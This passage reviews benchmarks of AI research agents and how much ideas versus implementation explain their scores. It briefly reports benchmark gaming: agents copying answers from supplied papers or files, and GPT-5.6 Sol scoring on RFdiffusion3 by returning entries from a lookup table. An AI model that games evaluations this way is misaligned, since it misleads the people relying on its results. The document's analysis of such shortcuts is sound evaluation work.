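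Voluntary hints are less useful for measuring the effect of the information. Agents would presumably ask for help on the tasks they find hardest, so scores with a hint could be lower than scores without one even if every hint helped. Researchers would still need runs in which they assign hints at random. They should also publish scores before and after the penalty for taking a hint, because otherwise readers can't tell an agent that took a useful hint from one that did slightly worse alone.

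### When the agent already has the idea

In *RExBench*, Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave agents the idea in every condition and varied only how much help they got with carrying it out. Each of the 12 tasks extends a published paper, and the agent receives the paper, its code and expert-written instructions describing the new experiment. One task extends a study that tested whether language models can learn invented words from definitions. The agent has to repeat the study with real English words that are given new meanings.

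At the first hint level, the agent learns where to find things, such as which file to edit or which document lists the settings. The second level adds a step-by-step guide to the expert's solution. The hints are cumulative, unlike the speedrun's three separate formats. The agent succeeds if its program's results match those of the expert's program. Where results vary by chance, they must fall within two standard deviations of the expert program's average.

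Edwards and colleagues combined six models with two scaffolds and ran each of the 12 resulting agents five times per task. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold, succeeded 33 percent of the time without hints. With hints, it succeeded 43 percent of the time, or about six more times in 60 attempts. GPT-5 in the same scaffold also reached 43 percent with hints.

Since the agents had the idea from the start, missing ideas can't explain the failures that remained. The result is therefore more direct evidence of an implementation problem than either of the other two benchmarks provides. But the agents, unusually, couldn't run any Python code, a restriction Edwards and colleagues imposed to keep run times under control. An agent had to write the whole experiment without testing it, and the researchers ran it afterward. Without hints, even the best agent's programs crashed about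 a third of the time. The researchers also rated how hard it would be to fix 24 errors in programs that ran but gave wrong results, and 16 needed only a small local change. An agent that could run its code would probably have caught many of the crashes, though not necessarily the silent errors.

Hints helped the better agents most and often didn't help agents that had scored zero. Edwards and colleagues infer that an agent needs some basic competence to use a hint. This fits the formula, in which an idea helps little when an agent's r is low, but here the same pattern also holds for instructions about the code.

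More detail could also hurt. On a task about a model trained on the board game Othello, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in every run with no hints or only the first level of hint, but failed every run with the step-by-step guide. The guide required using an existing helper function, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't use correctly, although it had been able to write equivalent code itself. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same guide and succeeded in all its runs, so the guide was correct.

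Edwards and colleagues also found that agents were less likely to succeed on tasks where the expert had needed to change more lines of code. The size of the codebase and the number of citations to the paper had no significant effect. This is consistent with the idea that *InnovatorBench*'s hints worked best where they called for a small edit, but 12 tasks are too few to separate the length of a change from other sources of difficulty.

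## How scores change with the amount of code and text supplied

*RExBench* always gave agents the idea and varied only the guidance on carrying it out. Other benchmarks also start from a known idea but vary how much of the original code or description the agent gets. Because the agent has the idea at every level, q is always 1 in the formula for hint scores, and any difference in score comes from r, the share of the human result that the agent achieves once it has the idea. These comparisons are therefore mainly evidence about implementation.

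*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave agents published code with three levels of help. The code came with its output at the first level, a file for building the software environment at the second, and only written instructions at the third. The best agent's success rate was 60 percent at the first level and 21 percent at the third.

### Removing functions from working code

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, AutoExperiment, varies the amount of code more finely. They took four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated and picked out 85 functions that the experiments need. Each task blanks out n of these functions, which average 26 lines. Using the paper and the remaining code, the agent has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results that are all within 5 percent of the originals. Each attempt is limited to 50 steps, 30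 minutes and $1 of model use.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5 percent of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6 percent with two missing. With five missing, most models passed almost none. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents' performance falls quickly as the task approaches writing the whole codebase from the paper.

Much of this drop would occur even if each missing function were no harder to write when others were missing too. If an agent writes each function correctly with probability p, and its successes are independent, it gets two right with probability p². For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 0.365 × 0.365, or about 13 percent.

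| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Two missing, predicted by p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 26.9 points, and compounding accounts for 23.2 of them. The remaining 3.7 points amount to three or four of the 94 pairs that Kim and colleagues tested, which could easily be chance. But all four models scored below what compounding predicts, and GPT-4o mini passed only two pairs when the prediction was about seven, so there may also be some extra difficulty.

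At n = 5, the same calculation predicts a pass rate of about 0.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its score at n = 1 already implies a score near zero at n = 5. An agent that got each function right 95 percent of the time would pass 77 percent of the tasks at n = 5, and 31 percent if it had to write all 23 functions taken from one of the papers. The same compounding occurs in Sinha and colleagues' running totals.

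Independence is only a rough assumption, partly because the functions differ a lot in difficulty, as repeated attempts show. GPT-4o passed 35.3 percent of the single-function tasks on one attempt and 48.2 percent when Kim and colleagues counted the best of five. If it had a 35.3 percent chance on every function each time, it would have passed 89 percent within five attempts. Instead, it failed about half of them on every attempt. Removing more functions lowers scores largely because it raises the chance that at least one of them is too hard for the agent.

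### Other things that change with n

The mix of papers also shifts as n rises. The functions in a task always come from the same paper, and a paper with more functions can form many more combinations of them. One of the four papers, about guiding image classifiers with explanations, supplies 33 of the 85 functions. It accounts for 39 percent of the tasks at n = 1, 54 percent of the possible pairs and 86 percent of the possible sets of five. Kim and colleagues drew up to 100 tasks at random for each n. Unless they balanced the draw by paper, which they don't mention, their results at n = 5 come mostly from a single codebase. If that codebase is unusually hard, scores would fall with n for this reason alone. Using the papers in equal proportions at every n would remove the problem.

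The number of experiments that have to match also rises, from an average of 6.1 per task at n = 1 to 8.7 at n = 2 and 11.6 at n = 5, because each missing function adds the experiments that depend on it. This is less of a confound than it looks, because an agent that writes every function correctly should match all the experiments, however many there are. But the experiments take time to run, and the limits on time and money stay the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent an average of $0.90 per task, close to the $1 limit, so it often had little of its budget left for a second function.

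### Surrounding code as a hint

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the paper. With one function missing from the code, it passed 34.1 percent of the tasks without the paper and 35.3 percent with it, a difference of one function out of 85. The researchers found that agents could often infer the missing details from other functions in the codebase, though they had expected the paper to be the main source.

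In one example, the missing function penalizes an image classifier for relying on parts of the picture outside the marked object. The file still contained the function's name and a short description, along with several other penalties written for the same purpose, and the codebase had a routine for turning the object's coordinates into a mask. The paper supplied the formula, which squares the importance of each point outside the object and sums the results. With these, the agent needed to write only a few lines of code. Its first version crashed because two arrays were on different processors, so the agent edited the function to move them to the same one.

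An agent without the paper could have guessed much of this function from its neighbors. If the neighbors are missing too, the formula may appear only in the paper, which would explain why GPT-4o without the paper failed every task at n = 4. But the evidence for a growing effect is weak. Compounding alone would leave GPT-4o with only one or two passes in 100 at n = 4 even with the paper, so the difference between the two conditions may amount to a few runs.

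Removing the surrounding code lowered scores much more than removing the paper. In a separate test, agents passed 13.9 percent of the tasks without retrieving any other code, 36.1 percent with all of it in the prompt, and 41.7 percent with only the most similar pieces. These percentages are consistent with 5, 13 and 15 passes on 36 tasks, so the difference between the last two conditions is negligible, though both scored substantially higher than the condition with no other code.

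The paper's text can help much more when the missing code is new. In *ResearchCodeBench*, Tianyu Hua, Harper Hua and colleagues (2025) had models fill 212 gaps in the code of 20 recent papers, with and without the paper's text. The strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored up to 30 percentage points higher with the text. Smaller models did no better or slightly worse with it, much as o3-mini gained little from the longest hints in the speedrun.

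GPT-4o is a weaker model than the ones that gained most, and may have gained little in Kim and colleagues' test because it was less able to use a long document. It may also have needed the text less because the papers were older. Testing newer models on AutoExperiment with and without the paper would help separate these explanations.

Even with the paper, the best model filled only 37.3 percent of the gaps. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, 58.6 percent of the errors on this benchmark were programs that ran but did the wrong thing. An agent that stops debugging once its program runs will miss such errors, so it needs another check, such as whether the program reproduces a number in the paper.

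An agent can copy numbers from the paper, though. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to replicate astrophysics papers, hides the relevant values, as Kim and colleagues do. It also reports scores on unmasked papers and treats them as a measure of the agents' tendency to cheat. Code can contain answers too. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 20 tasks with exploitable shortcuts at CORE-Bench's hardest level. The shortcuts they looked for included reading the answer from a file that came with the code. Supplying more material can therefore raise a score without improving the agent's implementation.

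### An abstract or the full paper

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on building whole AI tools for biology. The three tools were ProteinMPNN, which proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein shapes; and a molecular design tool that the researchers leave unnamed because its code is a commercial secret.

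Each agent received either the abstract of the paper about the tool or the full paper with its supplements. In both conditions it had the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and a way to measure its own progress, and it could use any design. The researchers ran each agent three times per condition and scored the finished tools on one main measure, as a percentage of the published tool's score.

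| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 101.1 (lookup) | 99.6 (lookup) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

Giving agents the full paper instead of an abstract raised their average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5 to 92.2. All four agents improved, and the 7.7-point gain is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though small compared with the score they reached from an abstract.

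The agents may have needed little from the paper because they already knew this tool, which dates from 2022. They could also fill in missing details with their own choices, since the score depends on how well the tool works, not on whether it uses the published method. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest another reason, that a full paper may lead agents to follow the original too closely when they have much less time and computing power than its developers had.

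Results on the other two tools give little evidence of how much the paper helps. On molecular design, every agent averaged between 99 and 102 percent in both conditions, which left no room for improvement. On RFdiffusion3, scores varied far more between runs than between conditions, and the high scores are misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol built a table of known protein structures and returned entries from it. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60 percent, but almost none of their proteins contained beta sheets, a common structural element found in 98 of 100 proteins from the published tool.

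No agent received the original code. As a control, the researchers ran it unchanged for 12 hours on one processor of the same kind. It reached 89 percent of the published score on ProteinMPNN and 0 percent on RFdiffusion3.

This control changes how to interpret the remaining shortfall. If an agent scores 90 percent on ProteinMPNN, it is 10 points short of the published tool but level with the human code under the same limits. On RFdiffusion3, even a perfect copy of the human code would have scored zero, so an agent's zero is not evidence of poor implementation. The time limit doesn't fully explain the shortfall, since a few attempts made some progress within it. Other hint benchmarks would benefit from the same control when the human researchers had more computing power than the agent.

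### When the original authors decide what to supply

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the agent receives the text and whatever its authors released, and has up to 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor to reproduce one result chosen in advance. A language model grades the run from its logs and files rather than from the agent's report.

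| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run | Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | 33 | 15% |

Each tier contains different papers, so the apparent steady decline in scores may not be due only to agents getting less information. Authors who release everything may also write clearer papers or choose experiments that are easier to repeat. Authors who release no code may have used methods that are simpler to rebuild, or reported results that nobody could reproduce. The researchers capped the computing time a task could need, but couldn't make the tiers equally difficult in other ways.

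RECLAIM includes papers without working code by design, so it can show how agents do on them, which a benchmark made only from papers with working code can't. It gives much weaker evidence of how adding code would change an agent's score on a given paper.

The results also don't follow the amount of information supplied very closely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reproduced 14 of 34 papers in the Run tier, 9 of 33 in Retrain and 4 of 33 in Reimplement. The difference between Run and Reimplement is statistically significant, but the difference between Run and Retrain is not. For three of the four agents, the average grade was higher in Retrain than in Run.

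Harder papers in the Run tier could explain this, but released material also creates new ways to fail. Agents measured the wrong released item, such as the wrong trained model, in 18 of 136 Run attempts and 9 of 132 Retrain attempts. For seven papers, the released settings or model description contradicted the paper.

The drop at Reimplement is clearer. All four agents did worst there, with 13 successes in 132 attempts, compared with 60 in 268 for the other two tiers together. In 38 of those 132 attempts, the agent's main failure was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually made such a check before they used much computing time. Across all tiers, failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of their budget, so most of these agents gave up or declared success with plenty of time left, which a longer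 description of the method would not fix.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent once per paper and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the rates are probably well below what the best agents could achieve, especially when the code is available. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench's hardest level, Nadgir and colleagues found that the top agent now succeeds on every task. CORE-Bench's papers are easier to run than RECLAIM's because its developers chose code that they had already checked. Results also depend heavily on the scaffold. Given the same information, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9 percent of the corrected tasks in one scaffold and 51.3 percent in another.

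The 34 papers in RECLAIM's Run tier would allow a better test of how the supplied information affects scores. Researchers could give agents all the materials for each paper, then hide the trained models, then hide the code as well. They would be comparing scores on the same papers, and could raise the existing budgets where the agent has to do more training.

### What a full paper leaves out

Even an agent given a complete paper lacks some of the information it needs to reproduce the work. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, measured this gap using PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild recent machine learning papers from scratch. Its marking schemes, which the papers' authors helped to write, list 8,921 requirements for 23 papers. Liu, Pei and colleagues count only 45.4 percent of these requirements as fully specified in the papers, and only 37.3 percent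 of those about writing code. Missing settings, such as learning rates, make up 26.2 percent of the gaps.

Some of these gaps are harmless because a competent researcher would fill them with a standard choice that works just as well. Others require a guess that can ruin the result. If an agent has the full paper and still fails to match the human result, it may therefore lack information, skill or both.

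An agent can also fail to use information that the paper contains. In an astrophysics task from *ReplicationBench*, OpenAI's o3 used the wrong equation for comparing statistical models, although the paper gave the right one. Both kinds of failure would lower a score in the same way, so researchers have to compare the agent's choices with the text to tell them apart.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, give a useful definition of what is missing. They count a decision as tacit knowledge if an agent can't settle it from the paper alone but could settle it with further resources. They then sort such decisions by the first resource that is enough:

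- the papers it cites, with their code, which may contain a component that the authors reused without describing it;
- the results of running the program, which may show that a setting makes training unstable;
- a large set of similar projects, which may share a convention that nobody writes down.

The same hint can be enough for a new model but not for an older one, because a model that already knows a technique can fill a gap in its description, as with the speedrun's hints on rotary embeddings. How much information a "full paper" provides therefore also depends on the model.

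Li, Wang and colleagues built a system that tries to supply all three resources and tested it on 40 recent papers. Its programs' results differed from those of the official code by 10 percent on average, compared with about 35 percent for the best competing system. Both systems used the same language model, which suggests that much of the competitor's shortfall came from the information and feedback it lacked.

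When the researchers removed the feedback from running the program, the average difference rose from about 10 percent to about 50 percent, a larger increase than from removing any other part. Some of this effect has little to do with unwritten knowledge. A program that doesn't run counts as a difference of 100 percent, so an agent that can't repair crashes will do badly even if the paper is complete. The system also keeps editing its program until the results are close to the published ones, so it may sometimes reach the right number without finding the missing detail. Human experts rated its code as more faithful to the papers, at 8.5 out of 10 against 6.2 for the best competitor, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

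### Research records made for agents

Liu, Pei and colleagues propose that researchers publish a package for agents alongside or instead of the usual paper. It contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with an explanation of each setting, the raw results, and a history of what the researchers tried, including failures. To test it, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 150 reproduction tasks from 15 papers. One agent received the package, and the other received the paper and its public code. Both agents' prompts omitted the target numbers.

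The agent with the package met 64.4 percent of the requirements and the other agent met 57.4 percent, in a score that gives harder tasks more weight. The gap grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones, where missing settings probably matter most. On one paper, the agent with the package rewrote the code in a different programming library and trained 17 models. The other agent had trouble with the original software and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out.

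The comparison favors the package because the researchers compiled it partly from PaperBench's marking schemes, which also supplied the grading requirements. The agent with the package therefore had some of the details that graders would look for, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to the format. The remaining failures are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell more than a third short even with the paper's content, the code and some of the missing details supplied by experts, so a lack of information is less likely to explain its failures than those in most hint experiments.

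The history of failures had a more mixed effect. The researchers tested it on five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine learning engineering, where the agent had to improve on a reference solution. One agent received the reference solution with a paper-style description, and the other also received a record of what earlier agents had tried. Neither agent received attempts that beat the reference.

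The agent with the history made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks, and much of the history's benefit was this saved time. On one task, which involved programming problems in Rust, it chose a good approach after nine minutes. The agent without the history spent about six hours on variations of its prompts before it noticed the same idea.

But the agent with the history finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, speeding up a calculation on a graphics processor, it kept to a design that the history recommended. The agent without the history overtook it by compressing the input to 8-bit numbers, which the history never mentioned. When the agents ran on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, the one with the history won both of these tasks. Liu, Pei and colleagues infer that a detailed record helps a weaker model find strategies it would have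 missed, but can keep a stronger one from finding something better. With so few runs, chance could have produced the reversal, and repeating each task several times with both models would be an easy way to check.

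## Experiments that test ideas and implementation separately

In a hint experiment, the same agent comes up with the ideas and writes the code, so the gain from a hint depends on both abilities. Adding more hint levels doesn't separate the two. To study ideas alone, researchers can judge them without running anything or have the same implementer carry out ideas from several sources.

### Recovering an idea from a bibliography

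*Reconstruction* judges ideas without implementing them. Its developers collected 643 recent papers, 120 from the machine learning conference ICML 2026 and the rest from five journals, including Nature Physics. For each paper, a model is given the titles and abstracts of the works in its bibliography that predate it, but not their authors or journals, and can't search the web. The model then proposes five distinct ideas, each with a short summary and the references that support it.

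Six other models judge each proposal by comparing it with the real paper's title and abstract. A proposal matches if it has the same research question and essentially the same method or claim. One of the papers measured how much language models memorize. Kimi K3 proposed training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and counting how many bits they store per parameter. All six judges called this a match.

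They also unanimously rejected a proposal by Claude Opus 4.8 about magnon condensates, in which many magnetic waves act as one. The real paper tracked how a condensate acquires a single phase. Claude proposed letting two condensates overlap and looking for interference, which might be a good experiment. The match rate therefore measures how often a model recovers one particular idea, not how good its ideas are.

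On average, 13.3 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's proposals matched, the highest rate of the seven models. Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest, at 5.9 percent. All seven did worst on machine learning, where their rates ranged from 3.4 to 8.2 percent.

These rates understate how often the models recover a paper's idea, because the five proposals have to be distinct and usually only one can match. A model that recovered every idea might score little more than 20 percent. The developers also calculated the share of papers for which at least one of the five proposals matched. For the best model in each field, judged only by the other leading models, that share was 55.1 percent, while 14.6 percent of individual proposals matched. The share of papers is more relevant for an agent with time to try five ideas.

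For the benchmark's main result, the developers had four leading models propose 20 ideas per paper, review and revise them, and hold a tournament to choose five. This raised the match rate to 36 percent, about 2.4 times that of the best single model, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55.1 to 57.1 percent. The tournament mostly chose several versions of an idea that a single model would have found anyway.

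For comparison, picking at random from the four models' original 20 ideas gives an expected match rate of 12.6 percent. A more useful baseline would be the rate for human researchers given the same bibliography, but *Reconstruction* doesn't include one. Its developers also haven't checked the judges against human readers, and the judges disagree: Claude and GPT models accept more matches than Kimi and GLM.

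### What a bibliography gives away

A bibliography is a strong hint because the authors compiled it after they had the idea. If a paper applies a technique from one field to a problem in another, its bibliography will include works on both, and the unusual combination suggests the idea. The bibliography also leaves out the thousands of papers that turned out not to matter. Judges in the tournament use this hint when they follow the instruction to favor the proposal that best fits "the latent research idea implied by that bibliography".

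Neither a researcher choosing what to do next nor an agent in the speedrun's no-hint condition has such a list. The 55 percent therefore doesn't estimate q, the chance that an unaided agent tries an idea as good as the human one. It could be too high because of what the bibliography reveals, or too low because an equally good alternative doesn't count.

One way to measure the leak would be to remove the references that point most directly to the idea and see how far the match rate falls. Another would be to replace the bibliography with a reading list that someone in the field compiled before the paper was written.

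A proposal also needs very little detail to count as a match. The leading models' proposals averaged 56 words, including the title, which leaves nearly every decision about the experiment open. Someone has to carry out such a proposal to find out whether it is any good.

### One implementer for every idea

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, had one model carry out ideas from three sources. They used Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 machine learning papers that AI agents had turned into research tasks. For each paper, the agents reproduced the human method, usually on a smaller scale, and wrote a program to score new methods against it. The score is called Frontier-Normalized Improvement (FNI):

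FNI = 100 × Σ wδ/(σb)

Here δ is the gain over the human method on one metric, w is that metric's weight, and σ is the standard deviation of the gain among a fixed group of leading models. The sum covers all the paper's metrics. The term b scales the scores so that the leading models' average absolute score is 100. A score of 0 means the model matched the human method, and a negative score means it did worse.

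The ideas came from three versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The first had no extra training. The second was trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning and ideas from other agents' attempts at research tasks. The third was also trained on 1,500 ideas with known results, with rewards for the ones that had worked better than others on the same task. Each version proposed one idea for each of ten papers not used in training. GPT 5.6 Sol then implemented all 30 ideas, with instructions to follow each one faithfully and not invent a different approach.

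| Source of ideas | Median FNI | Mean FNI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| After training on examples | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| After training on results | 106.3 | 89.9 |

Because the implementer was the same, the differences should come from the ideas. This is an advantage over a hint experiment, but the evidence from 30 runs is weak. The median rose by 158 percent and the mean by 75 percent, and which stage of training helped more depends on which of the two is used. Lu and colleagues report that the spread between papers also grew, so the gain was not uniform.

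The 38-point rise in the mean could be due to chance. On the scoring scale, leading models' scores on a single paper have a standard deviation of about 100. If scores in this test vary as much, the difference between two means of ten papers has a standard error of about 45, which is larger than the rise. Testing several ideas per paper, with several runs per idea, would show whether the rise is real.

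Lu and colleagues also conclude that the trained model's ideas reached the level of leading models, since the median passed 100. That comparison doesn't hold the implementer fixed, because the leading models had implemented their own ideas, some probably less skillfully than GPT 5.6 Sol would have. Only the comparison between the three versions of Qwen3-8B isolates the ideas.

Even the untrained version's ideas beat the human method on the typical paper. This may be because a small model has decent ideas, or because GPT 5.6 Sol can get good results from almost any idea by adjusting the details. The 30 runs can't separate these explanations, because none of them tested GPT 5.6 Sol with a deliberately poor idea or with no idea.

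The training may also have taught the small model to describe its ideas more completely. A proposal that specifies the settings is easier to implement than one that doesn't, even if the central idea is the same. Rewriting all the proposals to the same level of detail before passing them on would help rule this out.

### Starting with or without the human method

Scientist World also includes a comparison that resembles a hint experiment. In "improve" mode, an agent receives the working code of the human method and tries to beat it. In "innovate" mode, it receives the problem, the data and a visible test, but has to design a method from scratch. On ten of the less expensive tasks, agents beat the human method in 84 percent of improve attempts and 74 percent of innovate attempts.

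An agent in improve mode can match the human method by changing nothing, so it doesn't have to reproduce anything, and the 10-point difference isn't a gain from a hint in the usual sense. Lu and colleagues don't include the condition that would test reproduction, in which the agent gets a description of the method without its code. FNI can't make up for the missing condition either, because they scale it separately for the two modes.

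Still, the 74 percent means that agents could usually do without the human idea on these tasks, whereas the hinted agent in ResearchGym never beat even the strongest older method. Scientist World used newer models, and its tasks are easier to win in one respect, because the human method may be tested in a setting it was not designed for. One environment, for example, uses only 50 classes of images from a much larger collection.

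### Human researchers as implementers

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 human researchers each implemented one idea for a new way of prompting language models and wrote a short paper about it. Human experts came up with 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Implementing an idea took 103 hours on average. The researchers chose topics they knew, such as factuality or coding, and the organizers assigned each of them a random idea from those topics so that they couldn't pick the ideas that looked best.

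The implementers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts rated the results on a scale from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from. The organizers compared these ratings with those the same ideas had received before anyone tried them.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
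| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterward, they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing baselines and high costs that nobody had mentioned when the ideas were only text.

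It is less certain that the human ideas were better. They scored higher than the AI ideas afterward on all four ratings, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts once. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall quality become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. Counting each idea once is safer because several reviewers judged the same project, so their ratings aren't independent.

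Unequal implementation probably doesn't explain the larger drop for AI ideas. Reviewers rated both groups almost the same for code quality and faithfulness to the idea. The people implementing AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 compared with 113) but knew their topics slightly better. Implementers replaced the human evaluations proposed in six AI ideas with automatic ones, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion.

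The novelty ratings of the AI ideas fell by a full point after execution, which is odd because running an experiment doesn't make its idea less new. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of everything else, so even these ratings are an imperfect measure of ideas.

The ratings before execution were much worse, correlating only weakly with the later ones in most cases. The AI ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to score somewhat lower on excitement afterward. This is a reason to distrust any division of blame between ideas and implementation that relies on ratings of unexecuted ideas, such as Li's estimate that ideas explain 71 percent of the gap between AI and human economics papers.

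The experiment can't show which individual ideas were good, because only one person implemented each of them. A low score could reflect a bad idea or a bad match between an idea and its implementer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, so the comparison between human and AI ideas may be different with a newer one.

### Separate models for ideas and code

In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied both the source of ideas and the implementer. In their system, MLE-Ideator, one model writes and runs the code. When it stops making progress, it can call a second model, which reads the history of the attempt and recommends one next step.

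The researchers tested the system on 51 tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of past machine learning competitions. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry and 100 matches the best. The table shows averages over three runs per task.

| Source of advice | Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes the code | Qwen3-8B writes the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 58.5 | 28.0 |
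| Qwen3-8B, trained to give advice | 58.4 | 29.8 |

A system with Qwen3-8B as both adviser and coder scores 25.2. Replacing only the adviser with Claude adds 2.8 points, replacing only the coder adds 28.0, and replacing both adds 33.3. The order of the replacements hardly matters because the combined gain is only 2.5 points more than the sum of the separate gains. In the invented example, by contrast, more than half of the gap closed only when developers fixed both abilities.

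The coder also contributes ideas, so these results don't show that implementation matters ten times as much as ideas on these tasks. The coder chooses the first approach by itself and rarely asks for help in its first 12 steps, so some of the 28 points must reflect Claude's better choices at the start. The adviser can also respond with code. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, it wrote formulas for several new measures, such as upvotes minus downvotes, divided by total votes. After the coder added them, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64.

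The scoring also hides some implementation failures, because the averages leave out runs that produced no valid entry. A task counts as zero only if all three runs failed.

On 22 easier tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran a control that the hint benchmarks lack, replacing the adviser with a fixed reply to every request for help. As the coder, Claude scored 69.7 without an adviser, 68.7 when the reply was that there were no suggestions, and 75.0 when the reply was to keep improving the solution. With advice from a second copy of Claude, it scored 80.1.

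The generic message accounts for 5.3 of the 10.4 points that real advice added, or 4.3 of 11.8 by the best of three runs, though the researchers describe its effect as slight. Much of an idea's benefit may be that it keeps the agent working. The same could be true of a hint, so a hint benchmark should include a condition that gives encouragement but no information.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as an adviser, rewarding it when its advice improved the score after a single step by the coder. When advising a Claude coder, the trained model scored about the same as a Claude adviser on average, and higher by the best of three runs (63.1 compared with 60.9). But it also recommended new features and data preparation more often, and changes to the model's architecture less often.

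The reward favors ideas that a coder can implement in one attempt. A more ambitious idea that needs an hour of debugging gets no reward, even if it would have worked better. The adviser therefore learned, in part, to suit its ideas to the implementer. This is useful for building a good system, but it makes the scores a less pure measure of the ideas.

### Human ideas at the start of an agent's search

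In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) twice compared human ideas with agents' ideas. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models not to show faults such as deception or flattering the user. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and its score measured how much of the fault it removed.

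For the first comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Chen and colleagues implemented their 30 ideas and ran each with three seeds. On all seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had a large advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They could test and revise their methods, and their result was the best of about 150, while the human ideas were never revised. The scoring also made it difficult for a first attempt to succeed. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark without noticeably damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero. A researcher who could see one result might have fixed some of these problems quickly.

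The second comparison is closer to a fixed-implementer test. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 from a direction the agent chose. In the first group, the agent had to implement the human idea faithfully before it could revise it or switch to another approach. The two groups reached similar scores.

Performance was similar at the two hint levels, which has several possible explanations. The agents may have had equally good ideas of their own, or a long search may have made the starting point irrelevant. All the runs also began with the same literature survey, which could have given both groups good ideas. The first program in each run would be the best evidence about the ideas themselves, because the agent had not yet revised it.

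### Crossing idea sources with implementers

These studies suggest a fuller design in which several implementers each carry out ideas from several sources. The ideas could come from the agents under test, human researchers and the published paper. A control condition could offer the implementer only encouragement to continue. The implementers could be the same agents and, for some tasks, human experts. Every combination would need the same budget, and an editor would have to rewrite the ideas to a common length and level of detail.

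Each source's average score across implementers would measure the quality of its ideas, and each implementer's average across sources would measure its skill at implementation. The design would also show whether better ideas raise scores more for skilled implementers. If they don't, the gains from better ideas and better implementation add up, as they nearly do in MLE-Ideator, and developers can improve the two abilities in either order.

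Hint experiments can't measure how well an agent would score if it implemented its own ideas perfectly (0.24 in the invented example). Having human experts implement the agent's ideas would be especially valuable because their score would be a practical estimate of that number, even though experts aren't perfect.

The design would also test the assumption, built into the formula for hint gains, that agents implement their own ideas no better than other people's. Suppose agents A and B each implement both agents' ideas. If each does better with its own, the difference can't be due to one agent having better ideas. Part of the gap between a hinted score and the human result would then come from the agent's unfamiliarity with the idea.

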